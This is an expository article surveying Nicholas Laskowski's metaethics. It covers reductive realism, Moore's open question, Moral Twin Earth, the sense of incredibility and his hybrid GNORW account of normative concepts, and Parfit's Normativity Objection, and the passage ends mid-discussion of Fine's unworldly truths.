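# Nicholas Laskowski on moral realism, naturalism and normative reasons

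## The position Laskowski defends and the alternatives

N. G. (Nicholas) Laskowski is a philosopher at the University of Maryland who works mainly in metaethics, the study of what moral thought and talk are about. Metaethicists ask what wrongness is, whether anything has it, and how anyone could find out, rather than whether a particular kind of act, such as lying, is wrong. Laskowski defends reductive realism about normative facts, which are facts about what is good, what is right and what people have reason to do, as opposed to what is merely the case. Reductive realists hold that normative facts exist but that none of them is fundamental, because other facts explain them completely.

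Laskowski received a doctorate from the University of Southern California in 2017, worked at Duisburg-Essen and at California State University, Long Beach, and moved to Maryland in 2023. Laskowski's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) also lists affiliations with two groups that work on AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory Lab at the Australian National University. Laskowski's forthcoming papers include a chapter with Nathan Robert Howard on authoritative normativity, the special force that moral requirements, unlike the rules of chess, supposedly have.

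### Realism and its rivals

Suppose someone judges that torture is wrong. Moral realists think the judgement describes torture and that some judgements of this sort are true, so moral facts exist. Expressivists think the judgement expresses an attitude towards torture, such as disapproval, and doesn't describe anything. Error theorists agree with realists that the judgement ascribes the property of wrongness to torture, but they think no such property exists, so it and all judgements like it are false.

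Philosophers disagree about how independent of human minds a fact must be for belief in it to count as realism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), realism requires moral principles that hold whatever anyone believes or feels. Laskowski (2023) uses a looser test in *The Stuff That Matters*, where a realist is anyone who thinks at least some normative things exist.

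Realists disagree about what normative properties are like. Reductive naturalists hold that they are identical to natural properties or entirely made up of them, while nonnaturalists hold that they are a kind of their own. "Natural" has no agreed definition. A common one is "the sort of thing that scientific methods can tell us about", but Laskowski prefers to equate the natural world with everything that goes on in space and time. Reductive realism is broader than reductive naturalism, since a theist who thinks that rightness is nothing more than obedience to God is a reductive realist but not a naturalist.

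"Reduce" is also ambiguous. Laskowski (2020), in *Resisting Reductive Realism*, understands reduction in terms of fundamentality, on which normative entities belong in a full account of reality but not at its most fundamental level. Other philosophers understand it as identity. The two accounts are hard to combine because a thing cannot be less fundamental than itself. This is less of a problem if the reduced property has parts. If rightness is the property of maximising pleasure, it is identical to that whole property and less fundamental than pleasure, which is one of its parts.

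Analytic and synthetic naturalists can both accept that what it is for an action to be right is for it to maximise pleasure. (Laskowski's own version has "good" in place of "right".) This claim is about the nature of rightness, so it goes further than saying that all and only right actions maximise pleasure. An analytic naturalist who accepts it thinks that it follows from the meanings of the words. On this view, the concept RIGHT breaks down into MAXIMISES PLEASURE roughly as BACHELOR breaks down into UNMARRIED MAN, and a person could work this out by reflecting hard enough on what "right" means. A synthetic naturalist accepts the same claim but denies that reflection on meaning could establish it. On this view, the two concepts pick out a single property, although neither concept contains the other.

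Laskowski regards naturalism as the default position because the sciences keep finding particles and things made of particles, and have never found a moral particle. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, a plurality of metaethicists favoured naturalism, but 26.56% accepted or leaned towards nonnaturalism, a share Laskowski finds striking and in need of explanation.

### Moore's open question

The traditional answer is an argument that G. E. Moore published in *Principia Ethica* in 1903. Moore's text is notoriously unclear, but philosophers now usually set the argument out like this:

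1. Take a theory on which goodness is some natural property, for instance pleasure, and turn it into a question: "Granted that this is pleasant, is it good?"
2. Some questions of this form are closed. Anyone who understands "Granted that Bill is a bachelor, is he unmarried?" already knows the answer, and a person who hesitated would show that they had not grasped one of the words.
3. The question about pleasure is open. A person can understand it perfectly and still reasonably wonder.
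4. The same holds whichever natural property one puts in place of pleasure.
5. So no natural concept gives the meaning of GOOD, and goodness is not a natural property.

Analytic naturalists have attacked the early steps of Moore's argument. They say that he tested only a few candidate analyses, and that a correct one might be so far from obvious that even competent speakers doubt it. Stephen Finlay, a metaethicist who defends an analytic view, adds that if "good" has one correct analysis, it has infinitely many incorrect ones, so analytic naturalists should expect a long run of failures. Most philosophers still think that Moore defeated analytic naturalism.

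Synthetic naturalists can concede that point, because step five conflates a conclusion about a concept with a conclusion about a property. They draw an analogy with water. "That is H2O, but is it water?" is an open question for anyone who has not learned the chemistry, even though water is H2O. Howard and Laskowski (2021), in *The World is Not Enough*, trace the reply to Saul Kripke's theory of reference. In the simplest form of that theory, speakers attach the word "water" to a sample, and the word then stands for that kind of stuff in every possible world where the stuff exists. The word has no meaning beyond what it stands for, so people can use it competently without knowing what water is made of. If "good" works like "water", the openness of Moore's questions shows only that nobody can find the nature of goodness by examining the concept.

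The reply removes an obstacle to thinking that goodness is natural, but gives no reason to think so. It also depends on moral words behaving enough like "water". Two well-known objections to synthetic naturalism challenge that comparison. One is Derek Parfit's Normativity Objection, which holds that competence with normative concepts is enough to rule out reduction. The other is a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth.

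### Moral Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam's original Twin Earth is a planet where a different substance, XYZ, fills the lakes and comes out of the taps. Its inhabitants call XYZ "water", and Putnam concluded that their word means something different from ours. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons built a moral version in 1991. In it, people on Earth use "good" to talk about maximising pleasure, while people on Moral Twin Earth use it to talk about conformity to Kant's categorical imperative. The word has the same practical role in guiding action on both planets. If an Earthling calls a certain killing good and a Twin Earthling says that it is not, the two seem to disagree. But if "good" works like "water", they are talking about different properties and are not actually disagreeing. Horgan and Timmons conclude that synthetic naturalism is false.

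Laskowski doubts that this argument explains the quarter. It depends on at least half a dozen disputed claims about disagreement and about how words get their content. More importantly, if it succeeds, it shows something about minds, namely that moral concepts are in some sense practical, so that two people can share one while applying it to quite different things. On Laskowski's reading, Moore, like Horgan and Timmons, describes what it is like to think with the concept GOOD but says nothing about goodness itself. In the 2020 paper Laskowski adds, following Mark Schroeder, that arguments of this form cannot show that every synthetic reduction fails.

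The thought experiment remains a problem for synthetic naturalists even with the division between concepts and properties. The water model also gave them a way to learn which natural property goodness is, by investigating whatever property regulates people's use of "good". Goodness could still be natural without the theory of reference behind this method, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a naturalist who gives up that theory needs some other way to tell which natural facts are the moral ones.

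Laskowski thinks that an intuition, rather than the famous arguments, explains why some philosophers still reject naturalism. Nonnaturalists often say that the normative is "just too different" from the natural, and many find it hard to believe that reduction is even possible. Laskowski calls this difficulty the sense of incredibility.

### From the meaning of "good" to its nature

Laskowski's first published paper helped a view opposed to the one he defends. Many metaethicists had by then rejected conceptual analysis as a method, as Laskowski and Finlay later recounted in *Conceptual Analysis in Metaethics*, and Finlay tried to revive it in his book *Confusion of Tongues* (2014). Laskowski's paper, *How to Pull a Metaphysical Rabbit Out of an End-Relational Semantic Hat* (2014), asks whether a theory of what "good" means could establish what goodness is.

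Finlay argues that "good" works like "tall". LeBron James is tall for a basketball player and Derek Parfit was tall for a philosopher, but nobody concludes that "tall" has two meanings; context supplies the standard. To call something good, on Finlay's view, is always to say that it raises the probability of some end, and context supplies the end. In a film studio, using a certain computer is good because it makes the film more likely to get edited. In an argument about eating meat, it is good that someone no longer supports factory farming because that makes it more likely that animals suffer less. Raising a probability is a natural relation, so Finlay's theory appears to lead to naturalism. It is also simpler than the nonnaturalism of Moore and Parfit, which seems to need one meaning for moral uses of "good" and another for uses like "good hammer".

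Laskowski replies that naturalism follows only with three further assumptions, and that nonnaturalists can reject them all:

- **Availability:** nothing nonnatural helps to determine which ends are available in a conversation to complete the meaning of "good".
- **Saliency:** nothing nonnatural helps to determine which of the available ends is the salient one.
- **Occupation:** no end that itself has a nonnatural component can fill the slot.

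Finlay answers the worries about availability and salience by saying that the relevant ends are the ones the speakers desire. Laskowski objects that people might desire nonnatural things. But these two assumptions matter less than Occupation, which concerns the content of what speakers say. Laskowski grants that when two speakers discuss a runaway trolley and only natural ends are relevant, what they say is entirely natural, however those ends became relevant. In "It's good for being just that we abolish private property," the word "good" may contribute only the raising of a probability. But if justice is nonnatural, the sentence is still partly about something nonnatural, and nothing in Finlay's account of "good" prevents this.

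A naturalist could extend Finlay's analysis to "just" and every other evaluative word. Laskowski answers that this would show only that no words are reserved for nonnatural things, which leaves open whether people ever talk about them. And a naturalist who could prove that no conversation ever involves a nonnatural end would already have won the metaphysical argument without relying on the theory of meaning. The objection blocks the inference from Finlay's account of "good" to naturalism, but it doesn't refute either one. It also lets nonnaturalists drop the implausible claim that "good" is ambiguous.

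### From speaking to moral facts

Terence Cuneo's *Speech and Morality* (2014) also starts from language, but from the act of speaking rather than the meanings of moral words. Uttering a sentence is not enough to assert, promise or command something. Cuneo argues that the speaker must also acquire certain rights, responsibilities and obligations. Someone who asserts something, for example, becomes open to rightful correction if it is false. Some of these obligations are moral. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* gives the example of promising. If it were not wrong to make a promise with no intention of keeping it, promising would not exist. Promising does exist, so there is at least one moral fact.

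Laskowski (2019), in *Moral Realism, Speech Act Diversity, and Expressivism*, questions which realists Cuneo's argument helps. Cuneo expects nonnaturalists to gain most from it. His main rival is Stephen Barker, who holds that an assertion requires only that the speaker express an intention that the audience engage with some representation of the world, for example by accepting or rejecting it. Cuneo calls this "advertising" and says that to advertise just is to make oneself liable to correction, so Barker's theory does not compete with his own. Laskowski replies that if asserting is advertising, then asserting consists of expressions and intentions, which are the kinds of things reductive realists appeal to. Cuneo could answer that the identification supports him equally well, since it would make advertising normative. Laskowski's point therefore denies nonnaturalists a special advantage,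 but it does not show that the argument favours reductivists.

Cuneo also describes cases in which people seem to perform speech acts without any such intention, including a cult member who pronounces nature eternal without thinking of an audience. Laskowski thinks these cases are too unlike ordinary speech to settle anything, and objects more generally that Cuneo examines few speech acts besides asserting, promising and commanding. It is not obvious that asking a question depends on moral facts, and if asking and asserting belong to the same practice, it is less clear that asserting does.

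Laskowski thinks expressivists can survive Cuneo's objections if they extend their view from moral language to all normative language, including the norms of speech. But an expressivist who treats both sets of norms alike must then explain why people nearly always agree about whether someone has made a request, yet constantly disagree about whether an action is wrong.

### Streumer's error theory

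In *Unbelievable Errors* (2017), Bart Streumer argues by elimination for an error theory about all normative judgements, including judgements about reasons for belief. He rejects nonreductive realism, reductive realism and the family of views that includes expressivism. Anyone who accepted the error theory would have to think that there is no reason to believe it, and Streumer holds that nobody can believe something they think there is no reason to believe. He concludes that his own theory is impossible to believe fully, and he defends it by arguing that our incredulity is what we should expect if it is true. In *Reductivism, Nonreductivism, and Incredulity about Streumer's Error Theory*, Laskowski (2018) gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that people do not believe the error theory because Streumer's objections to its rivals leave too many gaps.

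One objection, from Streumer, concerns Fred, who lives in a community so depraved that the property of maximising suffering regulates its use of "right". On the water model, Fred speaks truly when he calls recreational torture right. Streumer concludes that no reductive view of this type can work. Laskowski replies that perhaps nobody can use the concept RIGHT without a desire to avoid maximising suffering. If so, Fred uses the word "right" to express some other concept, and his remark is not about rightness. Laskowski does not claim to know that this view is correct. He needs only that it is available to defeat the claim that no version could be true. However, if Fred has a different concept, it is hard to see how we disagree with him about torture, which is the complaint that Horgan and Timmons press. Laskowski can set that complaint aside only because Streumer says that his objection does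 not rest on disagreement.

Streumer argues against nonreductive realism by supposing that a simple utilitarianism is correct, so that necessarily an action is right if and only if it maximises happiness. He also holds that two predicates ascribe the same property whenever they necessarily apply to the same things. It follows that rightness is the property of maximising happiness, and that nonreductive realism about rightness is false. Laskowski responds with the example of Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, whom scholars generally read as accepting the "if and only if" claim while denying that rightness is reducible. Sidgwick may have been mistaken, but he does not seem to have been confused, and Streumer's test for sameness of property rules out Sidgwick's position. Similarly, a triangle has three angles exactly when it has three sides, but many philosophers think these are two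 properties.

This defence of the nonnaturalist also weakens the case for Laskowski's own side, because Frank Jackson's best-known argument for naturalism relies on the same test. If no two possible worlds can match in every natural respect and differ morally, then some natural property, however long its description, accompanies wrongness in every possible world, and by Streumer's test that property is wrongness. Reductive realists who follow Laskowski in rejecting the test cannot use this argument. They can still argue that a world with only one kind of thing in it is simpler, but Laskowski conceded in 2014 that this persuades few nonnaturalists, who already admit that their view is the more extravagant one.

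## Why reduction is hard to believe: a theory of normative concepts

The claim that goodness is nothing more than maximising pleasure strikes many philosophers as not only false but somehow incoherent. Hardly anyone reacts this way to the claim that pure alcohol is a compound of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen. In *The sense of incredibility in ethics*, Laskowski (2017) quotes several nonnaturalists who report the reaction, including David Enoch, the source of the "just too different" slogan. To convey this sense of incredibility, Laskowski invites readers to think about a reductive claim and notice their own response, without giving a strict definition.

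Laskowski and David Copp, another prominent naturalist, both have this reaction too, so it isn't confined to people with a nonnaturalist theory to defend. The evidence for it is testimony from philosophers, though, and when Laskowski returned to the subject in 2020, nobody had experimental data on why they react this way.

### Does the disbelief come from bad theories?

Mark Schroeder thinks philosophers resist reduction because nobody has shown them a good one. A reduction of wrongness should make wrongness less mysterious by explaining what people already know about it, and only working through the details can show whether it does. Much of the debate leaves those details out. Frank Jackson's argument, for example, implies that some natural property is wrongness but doesn't identify which one. If Schroeder is right, the way to overcome the resistance is to defend better reductions.

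Laskowski thinks the disbelief comes before any experience of failed reductions. Enoch accepts that philosophers can assess reductions one at a time, but adds that the denial of reduction may itself be among the things a theory of ethics has to respect. A philosopher who reasons like this will reject reductions that nobody has thought of yet. Laskowski calls this circumstantial evidence, which seems right, since it shows only how one leading nonnaturalist treats the intuition. Schroeder could reply that a long run of bad theories produced the intuition. Laskowski also gives the example of a student in a first ethics lecture who cannot take seriously the idea that wrongness is failing to maximise pleasure. This is harder for Schroeder to explain, because the student hasn't yet seen any reductions fail.

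### Looking for the source in the concepts

If argument doesn't produce the disbelief, the concepts people use to think about reductive claims might. Parfit and Enoch both stress how differently normative and natural concepts work when someone is deciding what to do. Parfit imagines a person in a burning hotel who must choose whether to jump into a canal. The thought "I ought to jump" bears directly on the choice. By contrast, Enoch says, the thought that pressing a blue button will maximise pleasure doesn't even address whether to press it. Laskowski accepts this difference but finds the same one between other concepts, where it doesn't lead to disbelief. The concept ME matters to deliberation in a way that PERSON WITH BROWN HAIR does not, yet Laskowski has no trouble believing "I am the person with brown hair who is typing".

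Ralph Wedgwood suggests that reduction seems impossible because nobody can define normative concepts in natural terms. Laskowski answers that the concept WATER probably can't be defined in terms of H2O either, yet chemists have no trouble believing that water is H2O.

In the 2020 paper, Laskowski considers an explanation of why reduction is hard to believe, drawn from contextualist views of "good" such as Finlay's. People who ask what goodness is might be unable to tell which end the context has supplied, perhaps because it is a desire they are unaware of. They would then fail to see what all good things have in common, and any theory about it would look hopeless. Laskowski tests this explanation by making the role of the end explicit. Suppose the claim is that, in every context, for an action to be good is for it to raise the probability of whichever end is salient there. Understanding this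 claim doesn't require identifying a particular end, but it seems as incredible as before. Contextualists have replies that Laskowski doesn't pursue.

The failure suggests looking for a deeper gap between the two kinds of concept. Perhaps normative concepts have no full analysis. On one theory, a concept is a prototype, a stored set of features that often occur together, no single one of which is required for a thing to fall under the concept. On another, called atomism, some concepts have no internal definition. Either way, reflecting on GOOD would never uncover MAXIMISES PLEASURE. This is close to the suggestion of Wedgwood's that Laskowski had rejected, but the 2020 paper keeps it as only one part of a larger explanation, because it faces two difficulties on its own.

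One is that philosophers also disbelieve the reductions of synthetic naturalists, who present them as discoveries that reflection was never supposed to uncover. The other is that Laskowski finds it extremely hard to imagine a world exactly like ours in every natural respect, with the same history of slavery, in which slavery is not wrong. This should be easy to imagine if WRONG has no connection to any natural concept.

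### Imagining slavery without its wrongness

Jackson's argument relies on supervenience, the principle that no moral difference is possible without a natural one. Many philosophers once thought exceptions to it were inconceivable. Several now disagree, including Gideon Rosen, who says he has no trouble conceiving of them. Alison Hills points out that a utilitarian who approves of a lie told out of kindness can easily imagine that Kantians are right to condemn it. In doing so, the utilitarian seems to imagine two worlds with the same natural facts but different moral ones.

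Hills and Anandi Hattiangadi both admit that some cases resist this treatment. For example, it is hard to imagine a natural duplicate of our world in which Hitler did nothing wrong. Hills suggests that people avoid the thought because it might give them bad habits, while Hattiangadi suggests that disgust holds them back. Laskowski replies that it is also hard to imagine a natural duplicate of our world in which everyone with dark hair is obligated to do a cartwheel on the third Sunday of each month, even though that thought is neither harmful nor disgusting.

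Laskowski's own explanation is that people cannot imagine the Hitler case because, when they conceive of the natural features of Hitler's actions, they have already begun to conceive of those actions as wrong. On this view, part of using the concept WRONG is using a certain natural concept. Laskowski illustrates this with contractualism, a family of moral theories that appeals to the complaints individuals could make against an action. Suppose an action is wrong when it "fails to generate the weakest individual complaint", that is, when some alternative would leave the most aggrieved person with less to complain about. Slavery has this property, because an enslaved person's complaint against it is far stronger than any complaint a slaveholder could make against abolition. If the property is wrongness, someone who conceives of slavery as having it is well on the way to conceiving of slavery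 as wrong.

### GNORW

Many people understand "wrong" without having heard of contractualism, so WRONG cannot contain the contractualist description. Laskowski proposes that everyone competent with WRONG also has a second, simple concept of the same property, called GNORW ("wrong" spelled backwards). People had the concept before it had this name, just as Laskowski feared missing out on events before learning the word "FOMO". The 2017 paper suggests that people might acquire GNORW by encountering actions with the property and picking it out as "that feature", and that after enough encounters they can recognise it again.

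Using WRONG then consists of using GNORW and having an active desire to avoid actions that are gnorw. The desire is essential because many unanalysable concepts, such as the one a person uses to think of that dog over there, are not normative. Laskowski calls this a hybrid view because it combines a cognitive element, the natural concept, with a noncognitive one, the desire.

The desire also explains disbelief in synthetic reductions. Suppose we discovered that being wrong is failing to generate the weakest individual complaint, much as we discovered that water is H2O. Someone who considers this claim thinks of a single property in two ways. They think of it as wrongness, using GNORW, which activates the desire, and they think of it under the contractualist description, using concepts that have no link to the desire. The two thoughts seem so different that the person takes them to be about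 two properties. Laskowski leaves open whether the thoughts differ in feeling or in what the person attends to, which matters because some philosophers argue that desires are never conscious. WATER and ME don't characteristically activate a desire in this way, so the explanation doesn't predict disbelief about them.

### Inference

Laskowski arrived at this view by considering slurs. Someone who uses an ethnic slur seems both to describe a person as belonging to a group and to express contempt for the group. Copp and others have proposed that people who use moral words also both describe something and express an attitude. The simplest version of this idea can be applied to thoughts, using utilitarianism as a stand-in for the true moral theory. On this version, believing that stealing is wrong consists of believing that it fails to maximise pleasure and desiring not to do whatever fails to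 maximise pleasure.

Schroeder showed that this makes some ordinary reasoning impossible. In Laskowski's example, Stan already believes that eating meat is wrong, so he has the desire. When he works out that stealing fails to maximise pleasure, he has both the belief and the desire, so he already believes that stealing is wrong and has nothing left to infer. But people do reason from the belief that an act fails to maximise pleasure to the belief that it is wrong, and they can hold the first while doubting the second. Copp raised the converse problem, that Stan could not infer that stealing fails to maximise pleasure from the belief that it is wrong. The simple version also turns the reductive claim into the triviality that failing to maximise pleasure is failing to maximise pleasure.

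GNORW removes these problems. Stan can believe that stealing fails to maximise pleasure without believing that it is gnorw, since neither concept contains the other, so he can infer either belief from the other. The only inference he still cannot make is from "stealing is gnorw" to "stealing is wrong", because anyone with the desire who has the first thought already has the second. Laskowski sees no reason why a theory of concepts must allow that inference, and it is hard to think of any ordinary reasoning that depends on it.

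This success makes the slavery case harder to explain. If Stan can think of the property under its utilitarian description without using GNORW, then someone can presumably imagine slavery under its contractualist description, and every other natural description, without using GNORW. They would have conceived of all its natural properties and still not have conceived of it as wrong. Laskowski could say that people apply GNORW by recognition, so that vividly imagining slavery triggers it. That would explain why the Hitler case is hard to imagine and the kindly lie, which people don't clearly recognize as wrong or not wrong, is easy. But it would make the Hitler case only difficult to imagine, whereas Laskowski claims it is impossible.

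### Must everyone share the desire?

On the hybrid view, everyone competent with WRONG has the same desire. Schroeder and Caleb Perl worry about this commitment. Laskowski finds it plausible that competence with WRONG requires a desire such as wanting to get along with others in one's society. Even if it does, wanting to get along with people is different from wanting to avoid gnorw actions, so the example supports only the weaker claim that competence requires some desire or other. Laskowski says that a full defence would take more space and that this desire is only an illustration.

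The view doesn't have to imply that people always feel motivated to avoid what they think is wrong. In the 2017 paper Laskowski borrows Ryan Hay's suggestion that the attitude could be directed at a type of action, since a person can be averse to a type without being averse to every instance. This helps explain how someone can believe that a particular theft is wrong and feel no reluctance to commit it, but not how someone can follow moral conversation without ever having cared about morality. Laskowski could say that such a person lacks the concept WRONG, as with Streumer's Fred, but he would then have to explain how the rest of us can disagree with them.

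Philosophers find reductions of goodness and of reasons incredible too, which suggests that the mind would need a simple concept like GNORW for each normative concept. Laskowski answers that there might be one basic normative concept in terms of which we understand the others, and so only one hidden natural concept.

The slurs that inspired the view may be its most awkward test. On a parallel account, a bigot who uses a slur for Irish people thinks of them as Irish while feeling contempt, whereas the neutral concept IRISH comes without the contempt. The bigot ought therefore to find it incredible that the slur applies to Irish people, yet we would expect a bigot to find this obvious. Laskowski admits that the case is tricky and difficult to judge without getting inside a racist's head. That is a fair caution, but if the bigot does believe the claim easily, an attitude attached to only one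 of two concepts isn't enough to produce the sense of incredibility. The explanation would also have to depend on something about the desire that accompanies WRONG, or about how the desire is connected to that concept.

### Related explanations

Copp (2020), in *Just too different*, traces the intuition to moral upbringing. As children learn morality, they acquire characteristic ways of thinking about moral properties. Like all rational agents, they also have an often unconscious drive to form beliefs that would vindicate their ways of thinking. The same drive leads people to think well of those they love and badly of those they are angry with. Copp argues that this drive does not track the truth, so the beliefs it produces are no guide to what normative properties are. Laskowski regards Copp's explanation as similar in spirit to his own but doubts that it needs the theory of vindication.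 That theory does, however, give Copp a reason to distrust the intuition that doesn't depend on whether a desire can make one property look like two.

Finlay has also moved towards a hybrid view. In *Defining Normativity*, Finlay (2019) calls it perspectivism and places it between cognitivism and noncognitivism. On Finlay's unusual definition, a theory is noncognitivist if it says that something other than what a judgement represents makes the judgement normative, even if the judgement also represents something. Laskowski's theory is noncognitivist by this definition, since GNORW and the contractualist description represent the same property and only the desire makes one of them a normative concept. The theory is still compatible with realism, because the property exists either way.

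That is in tension with a position Laskowski defended soon afterwards. Matti Eklund argues that a concept is normative because of its role in people's thinking, and rejects what he calls the Metaphysical view, on which a concept is normative because it refers to a normative property. In *What Makes Normative Concepts Normative*, Laskowski and Hernandez (2021) reply that Eklund's objection to the Metaphysical view is doubtful and that several versions of the view are plausible. The simplest version is hard to combine with reductive realism. If wrongness is the contractualist property, then the contractualist description refers to a normative property, so on this version it expresses a normative concept just as much as "wrong" does.

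Philosophers also find it hard to believe that consciousness, meaning what experiences are like for the person having them, is physical. In *Phenomenal, normative, and other explanatory gaps*, Mehta offers a single explanation for both cases. People who understand "water" know roughly what a substance has to do to be water, such as fill rivers and lakes, and chemistry shows that H2O does it. Understanding the concepts of goodness and conscious experience doesn't provide comparable knowledge, at least not without using other concepts from the same family, normative or phenomenal. Mehta's reason is that each family includes basic concepts, which refer to things without relying on other concepts. We may have these basic concepts because evolution gave us specialised mental systems, such as one for governing preferences, and we need concepts that exchange information with them.

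An opponent of reduction could add that such basic concepts refer to fundamental properties. Mehta replies that this explains nothing further and isn't plausible in itself. A creature with inborn detectors for hydrogen, oxygen and chemical bonds could have a basic concept of water, even though water isn't fundamental.

Laskowski doubts that one explanation can cover both consciousness and normativity. Philosophers readily conceive of zombies, which are physical duplicates of people without any consciousness, but struggle to conceive of a natural duplicate of our world where slavery is not wrong. Mehta could reply that it may be a conceptual truth that killing a person purely for sport is wrong. Such a truth gives a sufficient condition for wrongness without explaining what wrongness is. WRONG could therefore be basic and still have enough connections to natural concepts to make the slavery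 case hard to imagine. Laskowski's view does better with words like "this" and "I". Mehta concedes that the concepts they express leave the same kind of gap, yet people happily accept that this (pointing) is a table. Laskowski's view would explain their acceptance by the lack of a desire in these concepts.

### How much is the intuition worth?

Francén and Moberger (2023), in *The limits of the just-too-different argument*, grant for the sake of argument that the intuition is evidence. Enoch reasons that normative facts are too different from familiar natural facts to be natural themselves. If "natural" means open to scientific investigation, then the fact that seven is prime is not natural, and neither is the fact, if it is one, that particles arranged like a table compose a table. But these facts don't settle how anyone should act either, and they seem as different from normative facts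 as the facts of chemistry do. By Enoch's reasoning, then, normative facts are neither natural nor nonnatural, so there are none. Francén and Moberger get the same result when "natural" means having causal powers, and they think it holds for the other usual definitions. Parfit's comparison with rivers and sonnets doesn't lead to the conclusion that there are no rivers, because plenty of things that aren't sonnets, such as brooks, are quite like rivers.

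A nonnaturalist might answer that "nonnatural" is a catch-all category, so varied that a sample of its members is a poor guide to the rest. Francén and Moberger respond by imagining an animal that breathes fire. No known mammal does this, but neither does any known non-mammal, and being a mammal implies nothing either way about breathing fire. So knowing that the animal breathes fire doesn't help us tell whether it is a mammal. They argue that, similarly, having causal powers implies nothing either way about being normative.

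Even so, reductive naturalists still need an answer to the intuition itself. Francén and Moberger allow that it may show that normative facts are *sui generis*, or of their own kind, within whichever larger category they belong to. Such facts could be natural in the sense that science can investigate them. But most naturalists, Laskowski included, deny that normative facts are *sui generis*, and Francén and Moberger accept that the argument may have force against these naturalists.

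Explaining why people have an intuition doesn't show that it is false, but it can show that they would have it whether or not it is true. If wrongness were nonnatural, and people's concept of it came with a desire in the way Laskowski describes, reductive claims would seem just as incredible as they do now. If the reaction would occur whether or not reduction is possible, it is poor evidence that reduction is impossible. This argument works only if the desire is enough to cause the reaction, which the case of slurs puts in doubt. A nonnaturalist can also deny that the reaction is only a side effect of desire, and hold that understanding WRONG is enough to know that wrongness could not be natural. Parfit argued for this, and Bedke (2020) tries to improve on the argument in *What Normativity Cannot Be*.

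## Whether concepts alone can rule reduction out: Parfit's objection and moral knowledge

Derek Parfit thought that we could know normative facts are not natural facts just by understanding the concepts involved, in the same sort of way that we know rivers are not sonnets, although he allowed that the normative case is much less obvious. He first raised this worry, which he came to call the Normativity Objection, in 1997, and still defended it in the last volume of *On What Matters* (2017).

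Synthetic naturalists compare their reductions to scientific discoveries. Parfit objected that concepts limit what anyone could discover. Before people knew the physics, heat might have turned out to be molecular energy or, as the phlogiston theorists believed, a substance, but no discovery could have shown that it was a medieval king or a shade of blue. So a naturalist cannot defend a reduction merely by saying that it isn't meant to be true by definition.

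David Copp accepts the point about heat and agrees that the concept of rightness probably rules out its being a rocket or a yellow rose. But Parfit needs the concept to rule out every natural property, including serious candidates such as Copp's own, conformity to the standards that enable societies to meet their needs, which isn't absurd in the way the rocket is. Bedke thinks Parfit repeats Moore's mistake. We may not be able to learn from our concepts which natural property goodness is, but it doesn't follow that our concepts rule out all of them.

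### Hard and soft naturalism

Laskowski's first reply to Parfit concerns another argument in *On What Matters*. Parfit divides synthetic naturalists into hard and soft. Hard naturalists think we could do without normative thoughts, since natural thoughts about the same properties would serve as well. Soft naturalists think we need normative thoughts. Parfit argues that hard naturalism is false and that soft naturalism is incoherent. He reasons that if we need normative thoughts, it must be because there are irreducibly normative properties that we can't think about in any other way, and naturalists deny that there are any.

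Laskowski (2015), in *Non-Analytical Naturalism and the Nature of Normative Thought*, replies that this follows only if we think normative thoughts solely in order to think about normative properties. A naturalist can say that we also use them to settle what to do. Laskowski illustrates this with the same simple version of the hybrid view that made some of Stan's inferences impossible. On that view, a normative thought combines a natural belief with a desire. Someone with the belief but not the desire would not be missing any fact, but they would lack part of what they need to decide whether to steal. The reply works equally well with GNORW.

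Parfit says that he is discussing naturalists who take normative claims to state facts, so he may not have had hybrid views in mind. Laskowski answers that this would leave Parfit's case incomplete, because Parfit meant to establish nonnaturalism by eliminating every rival. That seems right, but the reply is not available to a naturalist who thinks that normative judgements are nothing more than beliefs.

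Parfit also assumes that irreducibly normative facts would meet the need he describes. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that even knowing mind-independent truths about what we ought to do does not settle what to do. If so, nonnaturalists too need something besides facts to settle what to do.

### The yellow rose

None of this affects the comparison with rivers and sonnets. Howard and Laskowski both sympathise with reductive realism and think its critics dismissed it too quickly. They recast the critics' objection as a dilemma about the meaning of words like "right". If naturalists model "right" closely on "water", they cannot explain how we know some obvious truths. If they loosen the comparison, they must give "right" a meaning that is hard to reconcile with naturalism.

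On the close comparison, "right" is like a proper name in that it stands for whichever property people first attached it to and has no further meaning. If you don't know what Bill is, you can't tell whether "Bill is not a yellow rose" is true, because someone could have named a rose Bill. Similarly, nobody could know that rightness is not a yellow rose without first investigating what "right" refers to. Howard and Laskowski think we plainly can know this *a priori*, without investigation, and they treat any theory that implies otherwise as refuted.

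Howard and Laskowski consider one reason why naturalists may have overlooked the problem. Laura and François Schroeter point out that nobody's word "water" could refer to Julius Caesar or strawberry jam, since referring to a thing seems to require knowing something about it. A naturalist who has explained how "right" refers might therefore assume that this also explains moral knowledge. Howard and Laskowski answer that it doesn't yet explain how anyone knows truths about rightness *a priori*.

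In a footnote, they admit that one of them, Laskowski, had defended a view "broadly similar" to the one they attack. That view was his account of GNORW, the concept people acquire by picking out a property as "that feature". Laskowski could reply that anyone who thinks "that feature of the action" already knows they are not thinking about a flower. But then the concept contains some description and no longer works like a name.

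Howard and Laskowski suggest that naturalists could adopt such descriptions openly. Perhaps competent speakers associate "water" with the description "the stuff in our taps, lakes and streams", and the word refers to whatever actually fits it. Speakers might similarly associate "rightness" with a type of action that a maximally informed observer would desire to perform. A rose is not a type of action, so they could know without investigation that rightness is not a rose. Howard and Laskowski don't endorse this description, and they think finding a good one is among the hardest tasks for this kind of naturalist.

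### Seven is prime

If competent speakers can know some normative truths by reflection, they may also know others that are less welcome to naturalists. Howard and Laskowski begin with an example from arithmetic. Someone who thinks that seven is prime partly because it is Monday has not understood what a prime number is, and nobody needs evidence to reject that idea.

Howard and Laskowski explain how we know this by borrowing a distinction from the metaphysician Kit Fine. "Either Socrates exists or he doesn't" is true in every possible world, but something in each world makes it true. In some worlds it is true because Socrates exists, and in the rest because he doesn't. "Socrates is identical to himself" is also necessary, but Fine thinks it holds regardless of how things are in any world. Fine imagines God choosing which world to create. God can decide whether Socrates exists, but not whether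 Socrates is identical to himself or whether two and two make four. Howard and Laskowski call truths that hold regardless of circumstances "unworldly".

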